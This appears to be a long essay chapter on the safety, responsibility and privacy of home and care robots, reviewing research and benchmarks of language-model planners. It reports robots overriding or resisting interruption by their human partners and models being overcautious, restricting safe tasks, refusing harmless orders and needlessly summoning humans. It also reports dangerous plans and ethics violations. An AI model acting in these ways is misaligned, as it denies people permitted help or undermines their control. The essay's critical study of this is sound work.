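The argument for using remote operators is that people still have much better judgement than household robots. An expert can see that a cup is steaming, or that the "rubbish" on the floor is a child's drawing. An opinion piece in The Robot Report goes further and argues that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with the operator making the decisions and the robot doing the physical work. It suggests that remote operation could be a lasting and useful service in homes, hotels and elder care, but that the company would have to be open about when a person is in control, protect the operator's anonymity and build strong privacy safeguards.

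However, the promised limits on the expert's access also make her less useful as a safeguard. If she can connect only during a session that the owner has approved, she isn't watching while NEO works autonomously. She can help with chores that somebody expected to be difficult, but she won't be there if NEO unexpectedly fails at an easy one. There may be nobody at home to see the failure either, since 1X advertises on its page that owners can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. The owner can monitor NEO through the app, but a person at work is a poor supervisor for the reasons in the table above.

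PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's service policy instead requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit. That adult can notice smoke or a crying child without any network delay. The requirement also removes part of the benefit, since the customer avoids the cleaning but can't spend that hour away from home.

A remote operator can intrude on a household in ways that someone watching through a hacked camera cannot, because she can use the robot to open a drawer or pick up a letter. The robot's owner may have agreed to this, but the owner's guests, children and plumber probably have not. Keeping operators anonymous protects them from harassment by customers, but it also makes it harder for a customer to complain about a particular operator, unless the company records who was connected.

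Blurring the video protects the people in the room, but if it hides their faces, the operator may miss that someone is in pain or isn't looking at the robot. One solution would be to blur faces by default and have the robot's software warn the operator when a person is close. Another would be to let a remote supervisor stop a robot that reports a fault, but not give her access to its cameras. She would know less about the scene, but she would not have to enter the home to stop the robot.

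### When a robot may refuse an order

Remote control depends on the robot obeying, but a robot should sometimes refuse an order. A home robot, for example, should refuse if a four-year-old asks it to pour bleach into a drink. *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2015) proposes that before accepting an order, a robot check whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now, whether the speaker's role gives them the right to ask, and whether the act would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small humanoid on a table refused to walk forward because it had detected the edge, then walked when the person promised to catch it.

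The demonstration shows why refusal is useful and how it can fail. The robot gave a reason, so the person could supply the missing fact. But it believed her without checking, and somebody could talk a larger robot into something dangerous in the same way.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows mathematically that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally, but this advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Engineers rarely know how good that model is in a real home, which is a reason to let the robot question an order but usually leave the decision to a person.

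A robot would need a much stronger justification for refusing to stop a task than for refusing to start one. Refusing to start usually leaves things as they were, while refusing to stop takes away the supervisor's last means of control. One such justification would be that the robot is holding up a patient who would otherwise fall.

Scheutz and Crowell studied a robot that could put its team's goal ahead of obeying its human partner. The person and the robot played a team exploring a planet. The person had to find and classify rocks, and the robot had to transmit the data to a spacecraft from a place with good reception, which only the robot could detect. Each task lasted three minutes and failed if no data got through. In the control condition, the robot always put obedience first. In the autonomy condition, if the team had found no transmission point after two minutes, the robot gave priority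 to searching for one, and the person could not interrupt it.

Five people did five tasks in each condition and then answered eleven questions, such as whether the robot had cooperated and how well it had followed commands. Scheutz and Crowell found no significant effects when they analyzed the ratings by question and autonomy. When they analyzed them by person and autonomy, they found that people differed in their average ratings and in which condition they preferred (p = .046 for the difference in preference, just under the usual .05 threshold). They conclude that there may be no simple answer to whether people accept a robot that decides for itself.

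With only five people, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference, so the lack of a significant effect of autonomy doesn't show that people didn't mind it. The result on individual preferences is also fragile, because the analysis seems to treat each person's eleven answers as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five people answering eleven questions about two conditions would give 110 ratings, but the published degrees of freedom fit 99, so one person's ratings for one condition may be missing. The robot also disobeyed to save a mission that the person wanted to succeed, and people may feel differently about a robot that ignores them at home.

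Later work from the same laboratory was more favourable to autonomy. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Paul Schermerhorn and Scheutz found that people accepted a robot's independent decisions when these served the team, and saw the autonomous robot as more of a team member. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014), Briggs and Scheutz studied protest instead of outright disobedience. They had people order a small humanoid to knock down a tower it claimed to have built. When the robot objected and showed distress, some people dropped the order.

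The original paper also reports a separate experiment with 35 people that did not involve disobedience. The robot's voice sounded increasingly stressed as its battery supposedly ran down. People who heard the stressed voice agreed more afterwards that robots should have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous, although the voice had not improved the robot's judgement. This suggests that people's willingness to accept a refusal is weak evidence that the refusal was right.

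### The responsibility gap

Suppose that a robot which has learned from hundreds of homes breaks an old man's wrist while helping him up, in a way that nobody had seen before. Who is responsible? The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires that she can predict and influence its behaviour.
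2. A machine that learns while in use can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. Therefore, it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm that such a machine does.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon that chooses to attack soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that this could happen, and the commander did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. He also holds that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

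The premise about war does not easily apply to homes. People accept many household accidents for which nobody is to blame, and a robot that caused fewer injuries than human carers do might be worth having even if some of those injuries were nobody's fault. Matthias's argument doesn't depend on that premise, so it matters more here.

The argument's first premise is the easiest to attack, because a manufacturer may foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict the particular movement that causes it. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but if she knows that it bites, she is responsible for leaving the gate open. 1X evidently foresees burns and cuts, since Road to VR reports Børnich's statement that NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy. If 1X later lifted this limit and NEO scalded someone, the company could hardly claim that the accident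 was unforeseeable.

Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself, because whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on the practices people set up around them. A company can decide, for example, not to release an update it can't test adequately. Sven Nyholm replies differently in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He sees such machines as acting in collaboration with people who direct them and can stop or change them, so he looks for responsibility among these people, much as one would look to a manager.

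Nyholm's reply works well for an Expert Mode session, in which an employee directs the robot. It works less well when NEO is alone in the house. One then has to look to the people who decided that it could be left alone. Because there are such people, a complete responsibility gap seems unlikely for home robots. Matthias's argument still holds in part, since each of them may have behaved reasonably. Nobody would then deserve blame, but someone could still owe the injured man compensation, which is a question for product liability law.

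In practice, establishing what happened may be harder than settling the philosophical questions about responsibility. An expert, the owner and the software can all move the same arm, sometimes within one session. Without a reliable log of who or what issued each command, nobody can use any of these theories to decide who is responsible for a broken wrist.

### Blame and the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame despite having had only limited control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the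 pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, partly fits the pattern. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The board also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was not simply a scapegoat, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people predictably fail at that kind of task.

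Elish's argument rests on a small number of detailed cases, so it can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. But it does offer a useful test for home robots, which is to compare each person's blame with the time, information and controls that person had. An expert who joins a session late and sees a blurred picture may have had two seconds to prevent an accident. An owner who pilots NEO from another city takes on the operator's role, perhaps without the training. The adult whom Tau requires to stay home is closest to the robot, but if she has no way to stop it, her presence does little for safety and makes it easy to ask afterwards why she didn't act.

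## What it means to be situated, and why it makes robots hard to test

Because a social robot is situated, whether a particular act is safe depends largely on the robot's surroundings at the time, so inspecting the robot alone can't establish that it is safe. An arm movement that helps in one room can injure someone in another. An operator who takes over the robot therefore has to look at the room before moving the arm. When no operator is connected, the robot's software has to perform this check.

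### Brooks and Suchman

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), described situated robots as dealing with the "here" and "now" of their environment instead of with abstract descriptions of it. He was arguing against the tradition of Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. A computer turned Shakey's television picture into a logical description of the room, and a program planned the robot's steps from that description. The rooms contained only some large painted blocks, and their uniform walls, careful lighting and dark baseboards made the edges easy to find. According to Brooks, Shakey worked only because people had prepared its rooms so carefully, and twenty years later no mobile robot working in an ordinary office could do everything Shakey had done.

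In systems built on this model, one cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting often took one to five minutes, which is far too slow to react if a person walks in. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through short chains of simple components. His robot Allen used sonar to keep away from people and obstacles, while another layer of the program chose a destination. Allen had no complete model of the room. Brooks argued that such a model was impossible to obtain and that a robot could act competently without one.

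Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985, published as a book in 1987), reached a similar view by studying people. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark challenge to the assumptions of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. According to Suchman, cognitive scientists of the time thought that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it in as much detail as one likes. She instead compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain itself. Similarly, "bring her the glass" can be short because the listener can look around and see which glass the speaker means.

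Suchman called this situated action. She wrote that every course of action depends on its "material and social circumstances" (quoted in the Norwegian text *Planer og situert handling*). She was pessimistic about machines because any context is open-ended, so nobody can write instructions that settle in advance what they will mean in every situation. The machine she was analysing had no language, and a modern language model is much better at filling in what an instruction leaves out. Her argument still shows that a designer's list of circumstances will be incomplete, but not that a machine can never respond well to a circumstance missing from the list.

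### Situated without a body

Brooks separated situatedness from embodiment with two examples. An airline reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests a second and its answers change as its database changes, but it isn't embodied because it deals with the world only by sending and receiving messages. An industrial spray-painting robot is embodied, since it has a body and corrects for gravity, but it isn't situated. It repeats a programmed series of movements without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it, so it would spray a person who stood in the object's place.

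He used the same two examples in a 2002 book, which Brown University's *Matsushita prototype robot vacuum* quotes. In the book, he also mentions a more specialised kind of embodiment, in which the body contains the whole creature. A home robot whose planner runs in a distant data centre isn't embodied in this sense, so a broken connection can cut it off from its planner as well as its operator.

A software agent can be situated even though it has no body. One example is an agent that looks after a company's live computer system by reading the logs, restarting crashed programs and deleting old files when the disk is nearly full. The system changes constantly as customers use it, and the agent is situated because it senses these changes and causes some of its own. Oren Etzioni defended this view in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, arguing that operating systems and databases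 are real environments and that experiments in them need less money and expertise than experiments with robots.

The software agent has no body, but the hazards it poses can still depend on context. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup and may be a disaster if there isn't. But an engineer can test the agent on a copy of the computer system and restore the copy afterwards. A robot in a family's kitchen is harder to test because she can't copy the kitchen and the family, or undo an injury such as a scalded hand.

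### People, customs and roles

A social robot's surroundings include people, who have roles and expect certain behaviour. Suchman has written that she came to machine intelligence with an interest in communication, whereas the usual models started from an individual reasoner. Her 1985 report quotes Ray McDermott's remark that "we are environments for each other". For example, a lecturer who sees puzzled faces explains the point again, and the new explanation changes the faces. Similarly, when a robot enters a room, a conversation may stop or a child may run towards it, so the scene is no longer the one the robot planned for.

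Whether an act is acceptable can depend on customs and roles, even when the physical action is the same. A robot may carry towels into an empty bathroom but not an occupied one. A nurse may send it to fetch a patient's tablets, but a visitor may not.

People also interpret what the robot does, and sometimes read too much into it. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found consistent advice in the answers. If a robot says "yes" when a patient asks whether her tea is cool enough, she may similarly assume that it has checked the temperature.

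### One instruction in four scenes

Suppose a robot on a hospital ward hears the instruction "bring her the glass".

| Scene | What matters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A patient in an armchair points to a glass of water, the only glass on the counter | Nothing makes the task unsafe or unclear | Bring it |
| The glass holds freshly made tea, and the patient's hands shake | The heat and her tremor | Let it cool, then put it on the table beside her, not in her hand |
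| There are two women and two glasses, and one glass has medicine dissolved in it | Which woman and which glass the speaker means | Ask |
| A visitor gives the order, and a notice above the bed says the patient must not drink before her operation | The notice, which a visitor has no authority to overrule | Refuse, and tell a nurse |

A robot that always obeyed would be right in one of these scenes, and a robot that always refused would be right in another. The tea is a context-dependent hazard, meaning that an ordinary act is dangerous only in certain circumstances. Some of these circumstances are hard for a robot to detect. An ordinary camera can't measure the tea's temperature, a curtain may hide the notice, and the tremor may show only when the patient reaches out.

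The right action can also change during the task. If the robot spills a little water on the way, it can wipe the floor and carry on. If it drops the glass next to a barefoot patient, it should stop and call someone.

Listing every dangerous scene in advance is impractical even for this one instruction. If twenty yes-or-no facts could matter, such as whether the drink is hot, they can combine into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, scenes. Testing one scene a minute would take about two years without a break. Engineers can greatly reduce this number by grouping similar scenes or testing the facts in pairs, but they can't test for a fact nobody thought of. A designer who remembered heat, tremors and fasting might still forget that some patients keep their contact lenses in a glass of fluid.

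### Three tests of language-model planners

Researchers have tried to measure how well language models handle such scenes as robot planners, using benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Three from 2026 measure different abilities. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's plan avoids danger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful orders. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separately scores the choice of response, the recognition of the risk and the proposed next step.

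| Test | What the model receives | What it measures | Size | Real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A formal text description of a scene and a goal | Safe planning | 23 models; 1,044 hard tasks out of 12,279 | No |
| Nakao and Takemoto | An order and a text description of a patient's room | Refusal | 72 models; 270 harmful and 270 harmless orders | No |
| Cui and colleagues | An order and one or more frames of AI-generated video | Choice of response, recognition and proposed handling | 16 models; 1,632 tasks | No |

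**Safe planning.** Zhang and colleagues specified the condition under which each dangerous action is dangerous. Putting a knife on the table, for example, is dangerous only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal without the robot taking any action while that action's danger condition is true. The model's input says that a child is near the table, but the model has to infer that this makes the knife dangerous. A program checks the plan, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wording.

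The tasks come from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and records of injuries from American emergency departments. A language model turned this material into tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that had passed the automatic checks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of the hard tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28% of them. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one failure, a delivery robot interrupted a church service instead of waiting.

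Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple product predicts the results well:

*S* ≈ *F* × *I*

Here *S* is the share of tasks that a model completes safely and *F* is the share it completes at all. *I* is the share of its plans that avoid danger, whether or not they would work, which the checking program calculates by treating every step as possible. Llama 3.1 405B had an *F* of 52.5% and an *I* of 52.0%, so by the formula it should complete about 27% of the tasks safely and about 25% dangerously. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had a slightly lower *I*, 41.4%, but it could complete only 0.5% of the tasks, safely or dangerously. If a model becomes better at planning but no better at avoiding danger, it will complete more tasks safely and more tasks dangerously.

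Nakao and Takemoto tested whether 72 language models would refuse harmful orders given to a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The orders included pushing a patient out of bed and showing a patient's health records on the room's television. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses violated at least one principle, and the rate for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

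Most families of models did better with orders to steal supplies or wreck equipment than with plausible orders, such as one to increase a life-support machine's oxygen supply immediately. An authorised doctor could properly give that order, so the robot needs to know who is speaking. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a model rejects openly harmful orders, but a weaker test of whether it understands roles. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models perform worse than they would in use.

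The four answers in the hospital table come from Cui and colleagues, who call them proceed, constrain, clarify and refuse. Their 1,092 "snapshot" tasks each show one image and allow these four answers. Another 540 tasks each show two to eight images of a job in progress, and also allow the model to recover from a failure without help or call a human. To pass, a model has to choose the right type of response, explain any risk, and propose a suitable next step.

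Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it passed only 56.1% of the snapshots and 61.5% of the longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.8% and 57.2%. In the snapshots, Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response in 72.6% of cases. It also identified the risk correctly in 69.6% of all cases, and it did both and gave a suitable next step in 56.1%. When it chose the right type of response, it usually identified the risk too, but it was less reliable at giving a suitable next step.

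Opus 5.5's errors were mostly on the side of caution. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went ahead in only 4.6% of the snapshots that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution. But it placed some restriction on 49.2% of the tasks that a robot could safely have done as asked.

These scores only partly measure how well a model reads a scene. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the text, it still passed 32.3% of the snapshots, compared with 50.3% with the images. The grader was also a language model, GPT-5, although it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time.

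### Do better general models close the gap?

Better general models have narrowed the gap, mainly by refusing more harmful orders. Nakao and Takemoto found that newer models had lower violation rates (the rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61), and that larger open-weight models did better than smaller ones. Medical training did not reliably help, since only seven of the 14 models adapted for medicine violated fewer principles than the general models they came from.

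Larger models are much better at making workable plans, but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Across the 18 open models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in workable plans but only 4.5 points in avoiding danger. If this trend continued, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to avoid danger as well as the best proprietary one. That is more than 100,000 times the size of the largest existing models, so increasing size alone is not a realistic solution.

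Three proprietary reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, avoided danger in 71–81% of the tasks, compared with 38–57% for the open models. Open reasoning models did not show the same advantage. Something in the proprietary models' training seems to help, but their developers haven't published enough detail for anyone else to know what. Zhang and colleagues tested the proprietary models in November 2025, and later ones may do better.

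Some of the apparent progress is only extra caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three models that avoided danger well, but it refused 34.4% of the harmless orders in Nakao and Takemoto's test and restricted 75.4% of the tasks that were safe to do as asked in Cui and colleagues' snapshots. It wrongly went ahead less often there than Claude Opus 5.5, so a test that counted only dangerous answers would have ranked Gemini higher. By the full standard, Gemini passed 40.8% of the snapshots and Opus 5.5 passed 56.1%.

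Training on safety examples can have the same side effect. Cui and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on 40,000 examples, which raised its snapshot score from 37.3% to 52.2%, above every open model they had tested. But in the longer tasks, the trained model restricted 71.9% of the jobs it could safely have continued. It also called a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1% before training. Such a robot would be safe largely because it did so little, and its owner might well turn the safety features off.

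### Do simulated tests predict accidents?

A robot maker could object that these results reveal little about real accidents. A dangerous plan in 28% of test tasks doesn't mean that 28% of chores will end in injury, because the researchers chose risky scenes, and Zhang and colleagues took their main results from tasks on which other models had done poorly. Most chores don't involve a knife or a child. Some of the dangers are minor, such as adding salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is. The planner is also only one part of a robot. Limits on speed and force may make a collision less harmful, and a person may take the glass before it spills. None of the three benchmark papers compares its scores with injury records from working robots.

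Zhang and colleagues argue that their test is easier than a real home because their models received a complete and unambiguous description of the scene, whereas a robot has to build one from imperfect sensors. They conclude that failure rates in actual use would be at least as high as those they measured. They also found that adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 planning tasks reduced the share completed safely by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

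The reply is convincing about the planner's weaknesses, but its conclusion about failure rates goes too far. The hard tasks are not a representative sample of housework, and a real scene may contain helpful cues that the formal description leaves out, such as a shout of "careful!". Kimi K2, a large open model, safely completed only 60% of a sample of tasks outside the hard set, so those tasks weren't trivial. But they were also about danger, so that figure can't be converted into an accident rate.

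Testing robots in real homes is also difficult. Cui and colleagues used generated video partly because dangerous events are rare in recordings of robots and unsafe or impractical to stage. Showing that accidents are rare also takes a very large sample. If a robot completes *n* handovers without an accident, a company can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*, assuming that the handovers are independent and typical of the robot's future work. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 handovers without an accident. It would arguably have to repeat the test after each major update to the model.

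Simulated tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a robot is safe. If a planner leaves a knife within a child's reach even though its input includes the child's presence, it has a fault that could matter in a real kitchen. A high score is weaker evidence, because the robot may still fail to detect the child.

### Written rules

Giving the robot rules, as Isaac Asimov did in his stories, only partly solves this problem. Some researchers call a long set of such rules a robot constitution. A general rule, such as "do not harm people", requires the planner to work out what would cause harm, which it can't reliably do. A specific rule, such as "never hand over a hot drink", is easier to apply but doesn't cover hot soup. Rules can also conflict. If a robot must never enter an occupied bathroom and must always help someone who has fallen, the rules need an order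 of priority for when someone falls in the bathroom.

Nakao and Takemoto gave a simple written reminder to the 17 models that had violated ethical principles in more than 80% of cases, telling them to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model became almost useless because it refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%. This is evidence against giving vague reminders to weak models. A detailed set of rules might work better with a stronger model, which is more likely to apply them sensibly.

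Rules work best when they need little interpretation, like 1X's rule that NEO does not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This rule prevents the accident with the tea, provided NEO recognises that the glass is hot, but it also means that NEO can't bring anyone hot tea.

### Planners that ask

Another remedy is for the planner to ask a person when it is unsure. One way to decide when to ask is a statistical method called conformal prediction. Engineers collect scenes that people have labeled with the right answer, and record the probability the planner gives that answer in each scene. They then set a threshold that this probability reaches in, say, 90% of the scenes. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one option is left, and otherwise asks.

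Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the planner gives a probability of 0.55 to the left glass, 0.40 to the right glass and 0.05 to doing nothing. Only the two glasses are above the threshold, so the robot keeps both options and asks which glass the speaker meant. If new scenes are statistically similar to the earlier ones, the options it keeps will include the correct one about 90% of the time.

A new home may not be similar, however, and the method can't help when the planner assigns a high probability to the wrong action. If the planner assigns a probability of 0.95 to handing over the tea because nothing in the picture indicates that the tea is hot, the robot will not ask.

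The best recent models usually ask when they should. Cui and colleagues found that in longer tasks that called for a question, GPT-6 Astra did not ask in only 7.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.1%, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. Avoiding unnecessary questions is harder. Opus 5.5 called for a human in 22.2% of the cases where the robot could have recovered without one. If a robot does 50 tasks a day and asks an unnecessary question in one of every five, it interrupts somebody ten times a day, and that person may start to say yes without checking. The person asked must also be able to answer, and a resident with dementia may not know whether she has already taken her tablets.

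### Run-time checks

A run-time check is a separate program that examines each step just before the robot carries it out. For example, it might block any step that puts a container hotter than 50°C into someone's hand, regardless of why the planner chose it. Allen's sonar layer similarly guarded against collisions by keeping the robot away from people, wherever the other layer was steering it. Because the check is separate from the planner, persuading the planner to adopt a bad plan doesn't disable the check.

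But the check covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down, so it doesn't solve the problem of the incomplete list. Blocking a step can also be dangerous, for example if the robot freezes while holding hot tea over a patient's lap. The program therefore needs a safe alternative for each step it blocks.

A run-time check also needs correct information about the situation. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the checking program always has correct information about whether a child is near the table, but a robot has to find out. They point out that sensors can detect the changes produced by physical dangers such as spills and burns, but no sensor measures consent or whether it is a bad moment to interrupt. Breaches of privacy and social norms made up 15.7% of the tasks in which models avoided danger most easily and 42.5% of the tasks in which they had the most difficulty avoiding it.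 Run-time checks are therefore weakest on privacy and social norms, where planners also need the most help.

The planner and the check can also fail together. If both rely on the same camera, neither will detect that the tea is hot. A thermal camera would solve that problem, and more microphones would help the robot recognise who is giving an order, but these sensors would also record everyone else in the room.

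## Sensors in private rooms: privacy and security

Many of the sensors that make a home robot safer can also reveal private information about the residents. A thermal camera that can detect hot tea can also detect that somebody is still in bed at noon. The robot needs cameras or depth sensors to cross a room without hitting anyone. Its microphones have to be on before anyone speaks, or it will miss the start of a command. It needs a map of the home to find its charger, and it has to tell the residents apart to bring the right person her medication.

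### Why a robot gathers more than a fixed camera

People can learn where a fixed camera points and undress somewhere else, but a robot carries its cameras from room to room. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, points out that a robot can follow and monitor its user because it moves by itself, unlike a phone or a watch. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021), in *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, distinguish physical privacy from control over one's information. A robot that records nothing could still violate physical privacy by entering the bathroom while someone is bathing.

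Memory adds to what a robot can reveal. For example, its software may detect that a resident is walking more slowly than last month. People also sometimes confide in social robots, which they rarely do with security cameras, partly because they have grown attached to the robots.

Users often misjudge what data a robot collects. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux describe a study of Snackbot, a workplace robot, in which most participants did not understand what kinds of data it gathered. Because of its humanlike shape, some did not consider that it could sense objects behind it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* cites preliminary results suggesting that people worry less about privacy when a system has a humanlike body. If this holds up, people may be less careful around humanlike robots even when those robots carry many sensors.

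### The path of one recording

Suppose a woman tells her kitchen robot that she has been dizzy since she started some new tablets. Her grandson is doing his homework nearby, so the microphones pick up his voice too. The table shows each step in how a robot that relies on a cloud service handles this recording, though some robots skip some of these steps.

| Stage | What it may hold | Who may have access |
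|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Both voices and a picture of the kitchen | Anyone who controls the robot's software |
| On-board computer | The recording, a transcript, the map and earlier conversations | The owner, repair staff, and anyone who steals the robot or buys it second-hand |
| Cloud service | The sound or transcript, the model's answer and the account details | The robot's maker, the model's supplier and the hosting company |
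| Staff | Clips attached to fault reports, or live video during a remote session | Support staff, engineers, remote operators and contractors |
| Training data | Selected clips, with labels that people have added | The people who label the clips, the model's developers and any company that later receives the data |

The woman loses control of the recording as it moves along this path. She can delete the copy on the robot herself, but she has to trust the maker to delete the one in the cloud. If developers have trained a model on the recording, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

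Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use large trained models. Their diagram of such a robot includes the cloud service, stored memory, outside software tools and telemetry (automatic reports on the robot's condition). A recording can leak from any of these, so a privacy promise that covers only the camera is incomplete. The researchers also found that earlier reviews focused more on attacks and defences than on privacy.

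Researchers have traced some of the data flow in a commercial robot, the G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a report on its state every five minutes. Its microphones captured sound continuously, with no light or other signal to alert people. The researchers could not confirm that any sound or video left the robot.

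*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer report on the same investigation, shows that the G1 sent telemetry without telling its user and had the equipment for surveillance. It does not show that anyone was listening, so its description of the G1 as a mobile surveillance system goes beyond the evidence. An owner could not easily find out whether anyone was listening, because the connections were encrypted.

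### From recordings to inferences

A raw recording contains what the sensors picked up, while an inference is a conclusion that software or a person draws from it, such as that someone is ill. The difference matters because a company can delete every recording and still keep the inferences. Participants in the Snackbot study did not distinguish between the two.

Ordinary data can support intimate inferences. Lights and footsteps at 3 a.m. suggest poor sleep. A second voice at breakfast several days in a row suggests a new relationship, which is also private information about someone who may never have spoken to the robot. Even battery reports might reveal when a family goes on holiday, because the robot moves less when nobody is home.

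Inferences can also be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 elderly residents have a certain illness, and that a robot's software looks for frequent trips to the bathroom at night. If it finds this pattern in 60% of the residents who are ill and 15% of the rest, it will flag 60 people who have the illness and 135 who don't, so only about 31% of the flags are correct. A doctor could use such a flag as a reason to ask a question. An insurer might use it to charge flagged residents more, because they are about three times as likely to have the illness as residents overall (31% compared with 10%), but most of the people who paid more would not have it.

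### What people tell robots

People seem to answer a robot's questions readily, even if they say they would rather not. In *How do people intend to disclose personal information to a social robot*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues had 113 visitors to a science festival in Barcelona use a robot called ARI, which recommended restaurants, took selfies with them and asked them questions. They could always choose "No answer". Afterwards, only 6.2% reported a high intention to disclose personal information to the robot, yet 98% had answered every question.

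The contrast is smaller than it looks. About 60% of the visitors gave middling answers about their intentions, so most weren't opposed to disclosure. They had also signed a consent form at a public event, and they answered by touchscreen. Many of the questions were harmless, such as what type of restaurant they liked, although others concerned allergies and disabilities. A visitor who tells a robot that she likes Italian food can refuse to tell it about her debts without being inconsistent.

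Warnings didn't help much either. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, the same team compared visitors who received a warning before each sensitive question with visitors who received none, and found no significant difference in how much they disclosed, either overall or in answer to sensitive questions. Aryania and colleagues observed that some visitors answered quickly and ignored the warnings. The paper appears to analyse the same 113 people as the team's other paper, since their ages, genders and overall results match, so the two count as one experiment. With only about 55 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a robot can protect people's privacy just by warning them.

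How much people disclose to a robot also depends on the topic. In *Self-Disclosure to a Robot “In-the-Wild”*, by Neerincx, Edens and colleagues, the humanoid robot Pepper questioned 80 festival visitors, who were most forthcoming about their attitudes and opinions. These festival experiments cannot show what someone tells a robot after living with it for a year.

### Whether privacy concern changes use

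The best evidence that privacy affects people's willingness to use a robot comes from an experiment by Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux. In December 2018, they gave 292 people in the United States a description of MIMO, a fictional companion robot with the same useful functions in every version. Half read that MIMO had a privacy certificate, complied with privacy law and stored data locally. The other half read that it broke privacy law, was on by default, ran extra analyses of the user's voice and had weaker security.

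People who read about the invasive version scored 0.65 points lower on a five-point scale of intention to use the robot, after adjustment for trust, social influence and other factors. The true effect may be larger, because reading that a robot breaks the law probably also reduces trust in it, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect. The two descriptions differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Some people may have objected to the lawbreaking and not cared about the voice analysis. Buyers also rarely get such a clear summary of a robot's privacy problems.

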